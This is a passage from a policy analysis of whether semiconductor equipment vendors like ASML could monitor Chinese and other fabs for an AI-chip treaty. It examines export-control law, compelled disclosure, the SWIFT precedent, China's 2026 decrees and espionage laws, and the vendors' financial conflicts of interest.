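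Under a policy of denial, ASML's engineers would stop visiting the listed fabs and diagnosing problems remotely. ASML would learn little from orders for spare parts, since it could no longer fill them. Fitting a treaty body's sensor to a scanner would probably count as servicing too, and sending the sensor to China might need a separate export licence. Someone might argue that receiving only a location signal isn't servicing, but a careful company lawyer would want written confirmation.

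ASML would keep its old records, but they would go out of date. IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. If, for illustration, one in twenty of 300 machines moved or changed hands each year, nearly 70 entries on ASML's list would be wrong after five years, which is how long the act would last unless Congress renewed it. The real rate could be higher. IO+ also reports that critics warn that Chinese chipmakers cut off from maintenance could take apart, modify and copy their scanners. A modified machine might no longer match its record even if it had never left the building.

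The House texts exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate. ASML could then keep visiting a South Korean company's memory plant in Xi'an while losing access to SMIC's production lines in Shanghai. This is close to the worst way to divide access for a treaty meant to detect an undeclared Chinese effort to make AI chips.

Fabs without ASML's help may well make fewer chips, as a supporter of the bill could argue, and that would also be the aim of a treaty limiting chips. But the treaty body would still have to find out how many fewer they make.

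The committee's version is less restrictive, because Commerce could grant a licence for a verification visit. But an American official would then decide, visit by visit, which Chinese fabs the monitor could enter, so the vendor would fail the test of taking no orders from a party. Even if Commerce approved every application, Beijing would know that a rival government could refuse the next one.

### Compelling disclosure

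Under existing law, a vendor's home government can get the records of where its machines went, on which the vendor's reports would be based. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States all require exporters to keep records and let officials inspect them. EU exporters must keep theirs for at least five years and produce them on request. American regulations impose a similar duty, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce issue subpoenas. Japan's ministry can demand reports from companies and send officials to inspect their premises. A home government may also have copies of many delivery records in its licensing files.

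Service data are less exposed to routine inspection, but a government could obtain them through an enforcement case. American courts can order a company's office in the United States to produce documents kept abroad if the office controls them, and what counts as control depends on the case. ASML has large operations in California and Connecticut. If an engineer in San Diego can open the log of a scanner in Shanghai, ASML will have difficulty arguing that its American office does not control the log.

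Officials may be able to get information from companies without an order. In September 2021, during a chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked manufacturers around the world, including TSMC and Samsung, for details of their inventories, orders and customers. The request was voluntary, but Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had other tools if companies did not answer. TSMC answered, and said it had disclosed no customer-specific information.

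The MATCH Act would create another voluntary channel. The U.S. House of Representatives substitute would require officials to set up a way for industry to share information confidentially while they decide which Chinese fabs make advanced chips. Few outsiders would know more about this than the people who service the fabs. A vendor might share information in the hope of getting a licence, and the treaty body would not learn what it had shared.

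Intelligence laws give governments less power over toolmakers than people sometimes assume. American national security letters go to telephone and internet companies, banks and credit agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Congress amended it in 2024, let the government direct communications providers, and some other companies with access to equipment that carries communications, to help collect foreigners' messages. A toolmaker is not an obvious target for either, though the cloud or network company that carries its remote diagnostics might be. The Dutch intelligence act of 2017 lets the services ask anyone for data, though a company may refuse, and lets them break into computers if an independent board approves. Any of these governments, or China's, might also take the data without the vendor's knowledge.

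European data-protection law would not help much, because it restricts transfers of personal data. That would include the engineer's name on a service report but not the number of wafers the machine had exposed.

### Secrecy orders

A company that receives an ordinary Commerce Department subpoena can generally talk about it, unless a court or a particular statute forbids it. National security letters usually come with a ban on disclosure. The Dutch act imposes secrecy on people who learn confidential information while helping the services, which can include a company that hands over its data voluntarily. Japan's secrecy laws cover designated state secrets and, since 2025, a wider class of economic-security information, but they mainly concern what the government has shared with a company. They give the government no obvious general power to stop a toolmaker from discussing its own records.

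So the legal power to impose secrecy on a toolmaker is patchy. This might be less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can have its own reasons for staying silent.

### SWIFT

SWIFT, a company that most of the world had treated as neutral, is one good test of all this. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by its member banks, and it carries the payment instructions that banks send each other. Before 2001 it kept complete copies of recent messages in two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia.

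After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served administrative subpoenas on SWIFT's American operation for data that might help trace terrorist money. The Belgian privacy commission later counted 64 of them. SWIFT complied and obtained some safeguards. The Treasury agreed to search the data only in terrorism investigations, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's representatives could watch them and object. The central banks that oversee SWIFT knew by 2002 but decided it was outside their remit. Bank customers did not learn of the programme until *The New York Times* and other newspapers disclosed it in June 2006.

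This could happen without SWIFT being an arm of the American government, because it had a building in Virginia. SWIFT stayed silent for almost five years, less because of a formal gag order than because the programme was classified and the company did not want to alarm its members. The overseers who might have objected had also decided that the question was not their responsibility.

SWIFT then reorganised its network and opened a centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it no longer kept messages between European banks in the United States, so the Treasury needed European consent to get that data. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a revised one took effect that August.

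Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible, and SWIFT must comply once Europol confirms this. The Treasury may search the data only where it already has reason to suspect a link to terrorism. Independent overseers in Washington, one of them appointed by the European Commission, can follow the searches as they happen and block any that break the rules.

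At first, the checks were weaker in practice than on paper. When Europol's data-protection supervisors inspected the arrangement in late 2010, they found written requests too abstract for anyone to verify properly. Treasury officials had filled in the details orally, on condition that Europol staff took no notes, and Europol had approved every request. In 2013, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had separately tapped SWIFT's network, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended. The Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in force.

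The Washington overseers are probably the most useful part of the precedent for chip monitoring, because they work where the data are used and can stop a search. A treaty body could ask for the same right over any government's access to vendor data. But the agreement was between allies who both wanted to catch terrorists, and it made secondary use of the data lawful only for that purpose. China would presumably want no secondary use at all, and would hardly accept an overseer appointed by the EU as its protection.

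Most of SWIFT's members stayed because they had no comparable alternative. Russia and China have since built their own payment systems. A Chinese fab that distrusted ASML might likewise keep using ASML's engineers as long as it had no substitute, so their continued access to the fab would be poor evidence of trust.

### The EU Blocking Statute

SWIFT's later history also tests Europe's legal protection against American sanctions. The EU Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. In August 2018 the EU updated the annex to include the sanctions Washington was restoring against Iran. That November SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway. It cited the stability of the financial system and did not mention the American sanctions, which had come back into force the same day.

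The annex to the EU blocking statute does not list the Export Administration Regulations. The European Commission could propose adding them, or the MATCH Act, and the addition would stand unless the Parliament or the member states objected. ASML would then break European law by obeying the American rule and risk losing American components by disobeying it, and Chinese counter-sanctions decrees could put further pressure on it. The Commission can excuse a company that would otherwise suffer serious harm, and ASML would have a strong case. The statute would strengthen Europe's position in a negotiation, but it probably wouldn't get an engineer into a listed fab.

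### Could a treaty change these laws?

Governments could change these laws, and a treaty serious enough to limit AI chips would be unlikely to leave export controls as they were. The American regulations already contain an exception for equipment that the IAEA and the international chemical-weapons inspectorate use in verification. Negotiators of a chip treaty could ask for a similar exception that also covers vendor engineers, parts, software and remote connections.

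A vendor's report can itself be an export if it contains controlled technical information and a Chinese official on the treaty body's staff reads it. The data would also need protection from subpoenas and intelligence requests, and the vendor would need the right to tell the treaty body about any such demand it received.

| Exemption | Who could grant it | Who could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| American permission for verification visits, parts, software and reports | The Commerce Department, or Congress if the MATCH Act is law | The same bodies, and Commerce can suspend a licence exception without notice |
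| Dutch permission for the same | The Dutch trade minister, or the EU where its own rules apply | The minister or the EU |
| Japanese permission for the same | The cabinet and the economy ministry | The cabinet and the ministry |
| Protection of monitoring data from compelled disclosure | Each country's legislature | A later legislature |
| A right to report secret demands | Each country's legislature | A later legislature |

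The American entries are the least secure. In US domestic law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, so a future Congress could restore a servicing ban by an ordinary majority. Presidents have also withdrawn from arms-control treaties without a vote in Congress. In 2025, as Amuse on X recounts, Trump agreed to suspend for one year a rule extending export controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies. That concession favoured China, but it shows how readily an administration will bargain over the scope of its controls. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that bind everyone override conflicting statutes, and Japanese law also ranks treaties above ordinary legislation, so exemptions written into a treaty would be more secure in both countries, at least while the treaty lasted.

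Protecting the data may be the hardest part to legislate. When the United States put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law in 1998, Congress shielded companies' confidential information from public requests but let federal agencies use it to enforce other laws. A similar clause in a chip treaty would permit the kind of use Beijing would fear. Without the clause, American prosecutors would have to ignore evidence of smuggling that their own government held. In either case, no statute could prove to a rival that an intelligence service was not reading the logs.

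Under today's laws, a vendor therefore fails the test of taking no orders from a party. A treaty could improve its position, but only for as long as the same parties kept their word. A treaty body's own inspectors depend on governments in the same way, for their visas and immunities. But excluding an inspector would be a visible breach of the treaty, while a vendor can lose its access because an office in Washington or The Hague doesn't renew a licence, for reasons it need not publish.

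The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires fabs that cannot be tracked to stop production. If tracking a Chinese fab depended on ASML's visits, the United States could make tracking infeasible by refusing to license them, and the treaty would then require China to shut the fab. Negotiators could remove the incentive to refuse with a rule that a gap in the evidence counts against whichever government caused it. If the United States then refused a licence, the fab would keep running and the treaty body would send someone else.

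## Chinese law on gathering information in chip plants

Even if the US, Dutch and Japanese governments granted every licence a monitoring vendor needed, its engineers would still have to collect the evidence in China. Suppose an ASML engineer repairs a scanner in a Shanghai fab, copies the log of how many wafers it has exposed, and sends the copy to an international body that wants to limit AI chips. No treaty covers the visit, and the fab has agreed only to the repair.

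Copying the log to find a fault is routine if the customer allows it, but sending it abroad for someone else's purposes could well break Chinese law. Penalties range from a modest fine for the company to a long prison sentence for the engineer, and the key legal terms are so vague that a lawyer would struggle to predict which would apply.

### Article 13 of Decree 834

In spring 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two decrees that affect this case. Decree 834 covers supply-chain security, and Decree 835 covers foreign laws that reach into China. The State Council adopted Decree 834 on 13 March and Premier Li Qiang signed it on 31 March, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime*. The government published it and brought it into force on 7 April. Decree 835 is dated 7 April but was published and took effect on 13 April, according to a 2026 note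 by the Japanese trade-security association CISTEC, *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行*. Several law firms confuse these dates, and some say both decrees were published on 7 April.

Article 13 of Decree 834 covers investigations and information-gathering about industrial and supply chains inside China. In the English text attached to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, it applies to any organisation or individual that gathers such information in violation of Chinese laws, administrative regulations or departmental rules, and the authorities are to deal with offenders "in accordance with the law". The article doesn't define a supply chain, set its own penalty or create a permit for gathering information.

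Lawyers disagree about how much Article 13 changes. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lists it among the new mechanisms and advises companies to consider pausing or adjusting their supply-chain audits. Steptoe, another American firm, reads the article as a cross-reference to existing data and security law, which does not affect legitimate audits but makes unlawful ones riskier. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* also finds no new prohibition. It suggests that the main target may be intelligence-gathering disguised as commercial research, but warns that the wording might also cover routine questionnaires.

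The text of Article 13 supports Steptoe's reading. An engineer breaches the article only by breaking some other rule, a condition that Morgan Lewis's summary leaves out. The advice to be careful may still be sound, because the article covers breaches of departmental rules, which a ministry can write without going to the legislature. If the industry ministry began to require approval for collecting production data in fabs, Article 13 would immediately apply to anyone who collected it without approval. Zhong Lun expects ministries to issue many detailed rules.

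Since 2004 China has required a licence for market and social surveys carried out for foreign organisations. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau fined the Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, about $1.5 million for doing such work without approval. A scanner log would be hard to call a survey, but a vendor that visited dozens of fabs and compiled their output for a foreign client would be doing something closer to what Mintz did.

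Steptoe also thinks Chinese authorities are more likely to accept inquiries made under multilateral frameworks that China has joined. This would help a vendor collecting a log for a treaty body that China belonged to, but not one collecting the same log for the US Commerce Department.

### Data, espionage and state secrets

If Steptoe is right, most of the engineer's legal risk comes from three older laws.

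The Data Security Law of 2021 is the most likely to affect the vendor as a company. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases the authorities can fine the company up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and close the business. An American prosecutor's request for the Shanghai log would clearly be covered. A treaty body might argue that it is exempt because it is neither a court nor a police force, and the article's wording does not resolve this. The article also does not mention copies that ASML already holds in Veldhoven, though sending them there may have required separate approval.

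The rules for sending data abroad depend on how the government classifies the data. Article 21 of China's Data Security Law creates a protected category of "important data" and a stricter one of "core data", which covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Article 31 regulates the export of important data, which generally requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under rules issued in 2024, a company need not treat its data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told it to or have published a notice covering that kind of data. A new instruction or notice could therefore make ASML's remote diagnostics require an assessment, even if the law and the logged data stayed the same.

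If the monitoring data were classified as important data, the Chinese state would also learn more about the monitoring. According to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026), rules in force since 20 August 2026 require anyone processing important data on a network to assess the risks at least once a year and report to the regulator. Regulators share these reports with the state security authorities. A vendor that handled important data for a treaty body would presumably have to describe the arrangement in its report.

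The engineer has more to fear from the Counter-Espionage Law. The revised version, in force since July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests. Article 4 applies when any foreign institution, organisation or individual, not only a spy agency, arranges for someone to steal, pry into, buy or illegally provide such material. The output of China's most advanced chip lines could easily count as related to national interests, so the engineer would have to argue that the material was not provided "illegally" and show that someone with authority had agreed.

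For a minor breach of the revised Counter-Espionage Law, the authorities can detain a person for up to 15 days or deport a foreigner. Under the Criminal Law, illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and a serious case can carry life. In 2024 the South Korean press reported that China had arrested a former Samsung engineer under the revised Counter-Espionage Law. He had been working for the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT, and investigators suspected him of passing chip information to South Korea.

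Under Article 13 of China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, secrets can include matters of science, technology and economic development. A foreign engineer may have no way of knowing that something is secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, arranged the purchase of a database on more than 30,000 Chinese oil wells for the consultancy IHS. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison, though officials had reportedly classified the database only after the sale. A register of the location and condition of scanners would be a similar document.

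### How Decree 835 works

Decree 835 deals with what China calls improper extraterritorial (or "long-arm") jurisdiction. According to the bilingual text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), the Ministry of Justice works with other agencies to identify foreign measures of this kind. Article 6 requires them to consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct it regulates has an appropriate connection with the foreign country, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. They may also consider other factors they think relevant. The ministry can then announce its finding, and nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so.

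CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, describes what can happen to a company that obeys the foreign measure after an announcement. Anyone who loses out as a result can sue the company. Officials may call the company in and tell it to change course. They may also issue a prohibition order forbidding that company from the particular conduct. The company faces administrative penalties only if it defies the order. These include fines and restrictions on trade, on staff entering or leaving China, and on sending data across the border. According to the law firm Reed Smith, criminal liability arises only where the conduct is already a crime under other Chinese law.

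The Malicious Entity List, a new blacklist under Article 8, covers foreign organisations and people who promote an identified measure or help carry it out. China can freeze a listed company's assets, expel its staff and forbid anyone in China to trade with it or give it data. The sanctions can extend to organisations that the company controls or helps to run. CTILS says the list is generally meant for politicians, think tanks and scholars, not commercial companies. But Article 8 has no such limit, and White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* treats the list as a risk for whole corporate groups.

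In special circumstances, Chinese citizens and organisations can ask the Ministry of Justice for permission to obey a foreign measure within a defined scope, giving their reasons. ASML's subsidiary in Shanghai would presumably qualify as a Chinese organisation, but the text includes no obvious way to apply for the parent company in Veldhoven, where managers would make the decision.

### A vendor obeys Washington

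The MATCH Act, an American bill that would extend a servicing ban to allied toolmakers, shows how these rules could conflict with a vendor's obligations. Suppose Congress passes it, American officials list one of SMIC's Shanghai fabs, and ASML stops its visits there.

China could respond under Decree 834 without first ruling on the American law. Article 15 allows an investigation when a foreign company interrupts normal transactions, contrary to normal market principles, and causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. A top chipmaker unable to repair its scanners would be an obvious example of such harm. CMS considers it unclear whether obeying another government's mandatory order violates market principles, so Chinese officials would largely decide. They could bar ASML from trading or investing in China, or forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. During the investigation,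 they could also question ASML's staff and copy relevant documents, which might give the Chinese government ASML's service records from other fabs.

China's next step would be to block the American rule itself. Because that rule would interfere with trade between a Dutch company and a Chinese one, the commerce ministry would probably act first under its 2021 blocking rules, which, as CTILS explains, take priority over Decree 835 when a third country is involved. If the vendor were Lam Research, an American company, there would be no third country and Decree 835 would be the natural choice. If the Dutch government had stopped the visits under its own export law, Beijing would find it harder to call the measure extraterritorial and might prefer Decree 834.

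Once a blocking order was in force, ASML's Shanghai subsidiary needed an exemption to follow the American ban lawfully, but its parent was legally bound by the ban and risked losing its American components if it ignored it. The fab could also sue for its losses. Casares-Lauritsen's *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* reports that a Chinese court has held that obeying a foreign restriction is no defence to breach of contract, and that the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model. In an earlier dispute at the Nanjing Maritime Court, a Chinese company sued under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and obtained a settlement of 99.7 million yuan, according to Morgan Lewis.

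So ASML could commit a civil wrong in China by obeying Washington, and a punishable offence if it also defied a direct Chinese order. Some of the punishments would also damage the monitoring. The American ban would already have stopped the visits, and a Chinese restriction on data transfers could then cut off any information ASML still received from fabs not on the American list.

Beijing might not go that far, since keeping SMIC supplied with ASML's machines matters more than punishing ASML. CTILS calls blocking measures double-edged and thinks the drafters included the intermediate stages to protect businesses and the economy. The American toolmakers stopped supporting advanced Chinese fabs in 2022 and have kept selling to other Chinese customers. But Beijing had neither decree then, and a ban covering ASML and Tokyo Electron as well would do China's chipmakers much more harm.

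### Enforcement to date

China has used its new powers mostly outside the chip industry. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules, against American sanctions on five refineries linked to Iranian oil. The order binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

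The first two findings under Decree 835 bear more directly on monitoring, because both concerned a foreign authority's demands for information. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to find out whether Chinese subsidies were distorting the European market. According to China Daily (2026), the Commission wanted data held on servers in China, including employees' emails. Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law, and failed to persuade two EU courts to suspend the investigation. On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice ruled that the Commission's inquiries were improper and forbade anyone to help with them.

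The ministry issued a similar finding in August about the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* quotes a ministry spokesperson who objected to the EU's "extensive and unnecessary" demands for information located in China. Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026), in *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, expect other foreign regulators to meet the same response if they seek data in China without a genuine jurisdictional link. A Dutch inspector who asked ASML for logs stored in a Chinese fab might meet that response. Debevoise thinks the Nuctech finding arguably applies outside China too, which would put ASML's Dutch headquarters in the same difficulty as its Shanghai office.

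In October 2025 China's commerce ministry put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them and how, on its blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, and forbade people in China to give it data. Beijing has also answered American chip controls by restricting materials that chipmakers use. It put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023, and in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, it banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2026 the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures over the American MATCH Act (MLex, *China opposes US MATCH Act, warns of global trade disruption, countermeasures*, 2026). On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesman condemned new American limits on chip exports as long-arm jurisdiction and promised unspecified "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions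 "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

### What Beijing would have to authorise

China could make the engineer's report lawful if it wanted to. It has let international inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Decree 835 itself allows China and another state to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction by treaty, and Article 36 of the Data Security Law refers to treaties as a basis for handling foreign requests. For vendors to monitor fabs, Beijing would have to:

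- authorise named staff to collect listed items, such as serial numbers and exposure counts, so that Article 13 of Decree 834 and the espionage laws no longer threatened them;
- confirm that those items are not state secrets, and promise not to classify them later;
- give standing approval for sending them to the treaty body, whatever category of data they fall into;
- order the fabs to cooperate, since a manager who feared the same laws would otherwise refuse;
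- agree that helping the treaty body does not count as carrying out a foreign state's measure under Decree 835, or as harming supply chains under Decree 834.

The last of these would have to protect the treaty body as well as the vendor. Article 14 of Decree 834 lets China investigate and retaliate against international organisations that it accuses of discriminating against its supply chains. A body that told a Chinese fab to halt production could face that accusation.

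The State Council could amend the two decrees by itself. Amending the three older laws would fall to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which also ratifies major treaties. But officials would still have to apply most of the permissions to each fab and each visit, so China could obstruct monitoring through what looked like ordinary administration. It could delay an engineer's visa, claim that a production line did military work, or start a data-security review and never finish it.

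If the United States, the Netherlands and China each independently approved 95% of visits on time, about 86% would go ahead. A host with something to hide would refuse the visits most likely to find it, so the other 14% would not be a random sample. A rule that counted missing evidence against the government responsible would help only if the treaty body could tell a pretext from a real security concern.

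Russia used a gap like this in 2019. Days after a deadly explosion at a missile test site, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations in the global network for detecting nuclear tests stopped sending data to Vienna. Russian officials said sending the data was voluntary. Because the test-ban treaty had not come into force, other states could do little except complain.

China could also use this leverage on monitors who did get in. An engineer who reports that a fab has exceeded its limit is accusing a government that can stop her leaving the country. Her employer may need the same government's permission to obey an American rule, because the exemption in Decree 835 is discretionary. Either might leave a doubtful finding out of a report without being told to. A treaty could remove some of this pressure by giving the engineer legal immunity and by setting a deadline after which silence from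 Beijing counted as approval. Beijing would then have to refuse a visit openly, and the other parties would know whom to ask for the reason.

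## The vendors' commercial interests

A vendor that monitored its own customers would have a financial stake in its reports, even without government pressure. A treaty body could allow for this if it knew the direction and strength of the vendor's incentive. The vendors' accounts show how much money is at stake, but they are less helpful for determining the direction of the incentive.

### What China is worth to the vendors

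Press reports often confuse two figures for China's share of ASML's business in 2025. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of total net sales, down from 36.1% in 2024, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives 33%, down from 41%, but this is a share of system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. A summary on Caixin Global's website (2026) applies the 33% to total revenue, and Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the 41% as a share of units.

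The 29.1% figure is safer to quote because it comes from a company filing, but the 33% is consistent with it. ASML's *Financial performance*, an extract from the annual report, puts 2025 sales at €24.5 billion for systems and €8.2 billion for service and upgrades. Chinese customers therefore paid a total of about €9.5 billion, including about €8.1 billion for machines if Zacks's 33% is right. The remaining €1.4 billion, for service and upgrades, is about 17% of ASML's worldwide service income and about 4% of its total sales. ASML sees inside Chinese fabs mainly through service work, but most of the revenue it could lose there comes from new machines.

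ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand* (2026). In its annual report, it had forecast €34 billion to €39 billion. It expects China's share to be about 20%, but here too the reports disagree about the base. In Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026), the chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, gives it as a share of systems revenue, while Anews' *ASML raises sales outlook as AI demand drives customer interest through 2030* (2026) gives it as a share of total sales. If Anews is right, Chinese customers will pay about €8.9 billion, not much less than in 2025. China's share is falling mostly because sales elsewhere are growing fast.

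Other vendors depend on China at least as much. Their figures below come from annual reports that cover different financial years, so the comparison is rough.

| Vendor | Financial year | Total sales | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2025 | €32.7 billion | 29.1% |
| Applied Materials | to October 2025 | $28.4 billion | 30% |
| Lam Research | to June 2025 | $18.4 billion | 34% |
| Tokyo Electron | to March 2025 | ¥2.4 trillion | just over 40% |

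### What the vendors told Congress

In October 2025, the US House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee that investigates threats from the Chinese Communist Party, published a study identifying the vendors' Chinese customers. Over 11 months, ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA gave the committee the sales figures it requested for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. Committee staff also used Chinese corporate records and public sources. They showed each vendor a summary of the findings about it and took some of its comments into account. They assumed the companies' figures were accurate and did not look for illegal conduct.

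The five vendors earned $38 billion from China in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than Chinese customers had spent in 2022. State-owned companies supplied 69% of the 2024 total. Five companies under American restrictions, including SMIC and the memory-chip maker YMTC, were among every vendor's 30 largest Chinese customers. Four of the five vendors got 45% of their Chinese revenue between 2022 and 2024 from companies now under restriction. Some of these companies came under restriction only in December 2024, so the percentage is weak evidence of whether the vendors respected the rules at the time.

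The committee also found that vendors outside the United States greatly increased their revenue from restricted companies as Washington tightened its controls on American vendors. It suspected that Lam had shifted some sales from restricted companies to newer ones not yet listed by Washington. Even when such sales are lawful, they can suggest how a company behaves when a rule limits whom it can sell to.

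The state-ownership figure probably matters most for monitoring. A vendor that reported a violation at a Chinese fab would often be accusing a company owned by the Chinese state, which also owns most of the vendor's other Chinese customers. The vendor could then lose orders from fabs not involved in the violation.

The study might also lead Beijing to doubt that vendors would be neutral monitors. A Dutch company and a Japanese company gave a US congressional committee information about their Chinese customers, and the committee used it to argue for much wider export bans. The committee also recommended putting location-tracking technology on equipment that vendors may still sell to China, to stop buyers from diverting it. A treaty body would want the same technology for its own purposes, and China would have grounds to ask who else would receive the location data.

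### Which way the money pulls

A vendor might protect its customers to keep their business. If ASML's Chinese sales earned its average gross margin of 52.8%, they brought in about €5 billion of gross profit in 2025. Managers would know that figure, and they might discourage an engineer from reporting a possible violation when the log was unclear.

Vendors' executives have played down how much they need China. The select committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that if China were shut out of any growth, customers would build the fabs elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made much the same argument. It looks stronger now, because ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects demand to exceed the company's planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, so ASML could sell a cancelled machine to another buyer.

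But executives have a reason to sound calm when they talk to investors about China. Their argument also assumes other countries are free to build the fabs instead. Under a treaty that limited AI chips everywhere, those countries might not be allowed to make up the lost production, though they could still buy machines for ordinary chips. No other customer can replace the income from servicing scanners already in Shanghai.

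Export licences create the opposite incentive. A vendor might report doubtful cases just to stay on good terms with the officials who decide on its licences. ASML warns its shareholders that it does not control the licensing process or the criteria for approval. IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026) presents the proposed MATCH Act as a threat to ASML's remaining Chinese sales. A vendor would have even more reason to look cooperative while Congress was still deciding on such a bill.

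A vendor could also use an accusation to hurt a competitor. SiCarrier, a toolmaker owned by the city of Shenzhen, wants to replace the Western and Japanese vendors across most of the production line. One of its subsidiaries has reportedly built a prototype DUV scanner that SMIC is testing. If a vendor reported that such a machine was running in an undeclared fab, and the treaty body halted the maker's sales, the vendor would gain even if the report were false.

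This motive is probably weaker for ASML than for the others. Fouquet calls the likelihood of major Chinese competition "pretty low", and the select committee finds that Chinese toolmakers have gained market share mainly outside lithography. Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron sell etching and deposition tools, where the competition is closer. The motives can also conflict in a single case. The Shenzhen state investment company that owns SiCarrier also owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, two chipmakers on the committee's list of shared top customers. A vendor that reported SwaySure would lose a customer, but it would also embarrass the owner of its rival SiCarrier.

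Vendors also have a duty of confidentiality that discourages them from reporting on any customer. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC compete with one another but buy from the same vendors, whose engineers see production problems that a competitor would want to know about. Contracts ordinarily require vendors to keep such information secret, so telling a treaty body could be a breach unless the customer consented or the law required it. Reporting could also alarm customers in Taiwan and South Korea, who are worth more to ASML than those in China.

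A vendor's staff may have a commercial use for the kind of data that a treaty would ask them to collect, which is a problem even if no government ever sees it. In December 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's local subsidiary with failing to prevent a former employee from obtaining TSMC's trade secrets. They said he had wanted the information to help the company win orders for etching tools.

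### The treaty as a threat to sales

The vendors' conflict of interest extends beyond particular customers, because a treaty that limited AI chips would threaten their main source of growth. ASML attributes the increase in its 2026 forecast largely to investment in AI, and some customers already want to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. A company in that position would have reason to hope that the limits stayed loose, and perhaps that the treaty failed.

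ASML also owns part of the French AI developer Mistral AI. In September 2025 it led a funding round for the company, investing €1.3 billion. At the end of that year ASML (2025) reported a stake of 11.1%, counting shares that Mistral might still have to issue, and valued it at €1.74 billion. Dassen also took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML says it invested because it needs AI to design and run its machines, and it describes Mistral's coding model as pivotal to their development.

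ASML's results already reflect its stake in a company that a treaty might regulate. A revaluation of the stake accounted for about €510 million, or roughly a tenth, of ASML's €4.96 billion net income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

It is hard to predict how ASML's stake in Mistral would bias it. Strict limits might prevent Mistral from training larger models, but they might also help it if they held back its bigger American and Chinese rivals. The stake matters much less financially than ASML's orders for machines that make AI chips. It is also easier to deal with, because ASML could sell the stake before taking on any monitoring but could hardly give up its interest in the chip industry.

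These interests probably encourage a vendor to stay silent in ordinary times, because it deals with its customers every week and leaving out an uncertain finding does it no immediate harm. In a confrontation with Washington, the vendor could quickly become more inclined to make accusations, since losing American components would endanger ASML's whole business and losing China would endanger less than a third of it. This is an inference from the size of the stakes, and nobody has observed a vendor in the role. If it is right, the direction of the bias would depend on relations between the United States and China.

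### The Applied Materials penalty

One vendor has already broken US export law in making a sale. In February 2026 the US Commerce Department fined Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary about $252 million for sending ion implanters to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the required licence. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. The department counted 56 violations, involving equipment worth about $126 million. Applied began building the machines in Massachusetts, then sent them to South Korea for assembly and testing before they went to China.

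Applied Materials' penalty was twice the value of the equipment, the most the law allowed for a penalty based on that value, but less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. It came about four years after the last of the shipments, which took place in 2021 and 2022. If a treaty body learned of a missing scanner after four years, the chips made with it might already be out of date.

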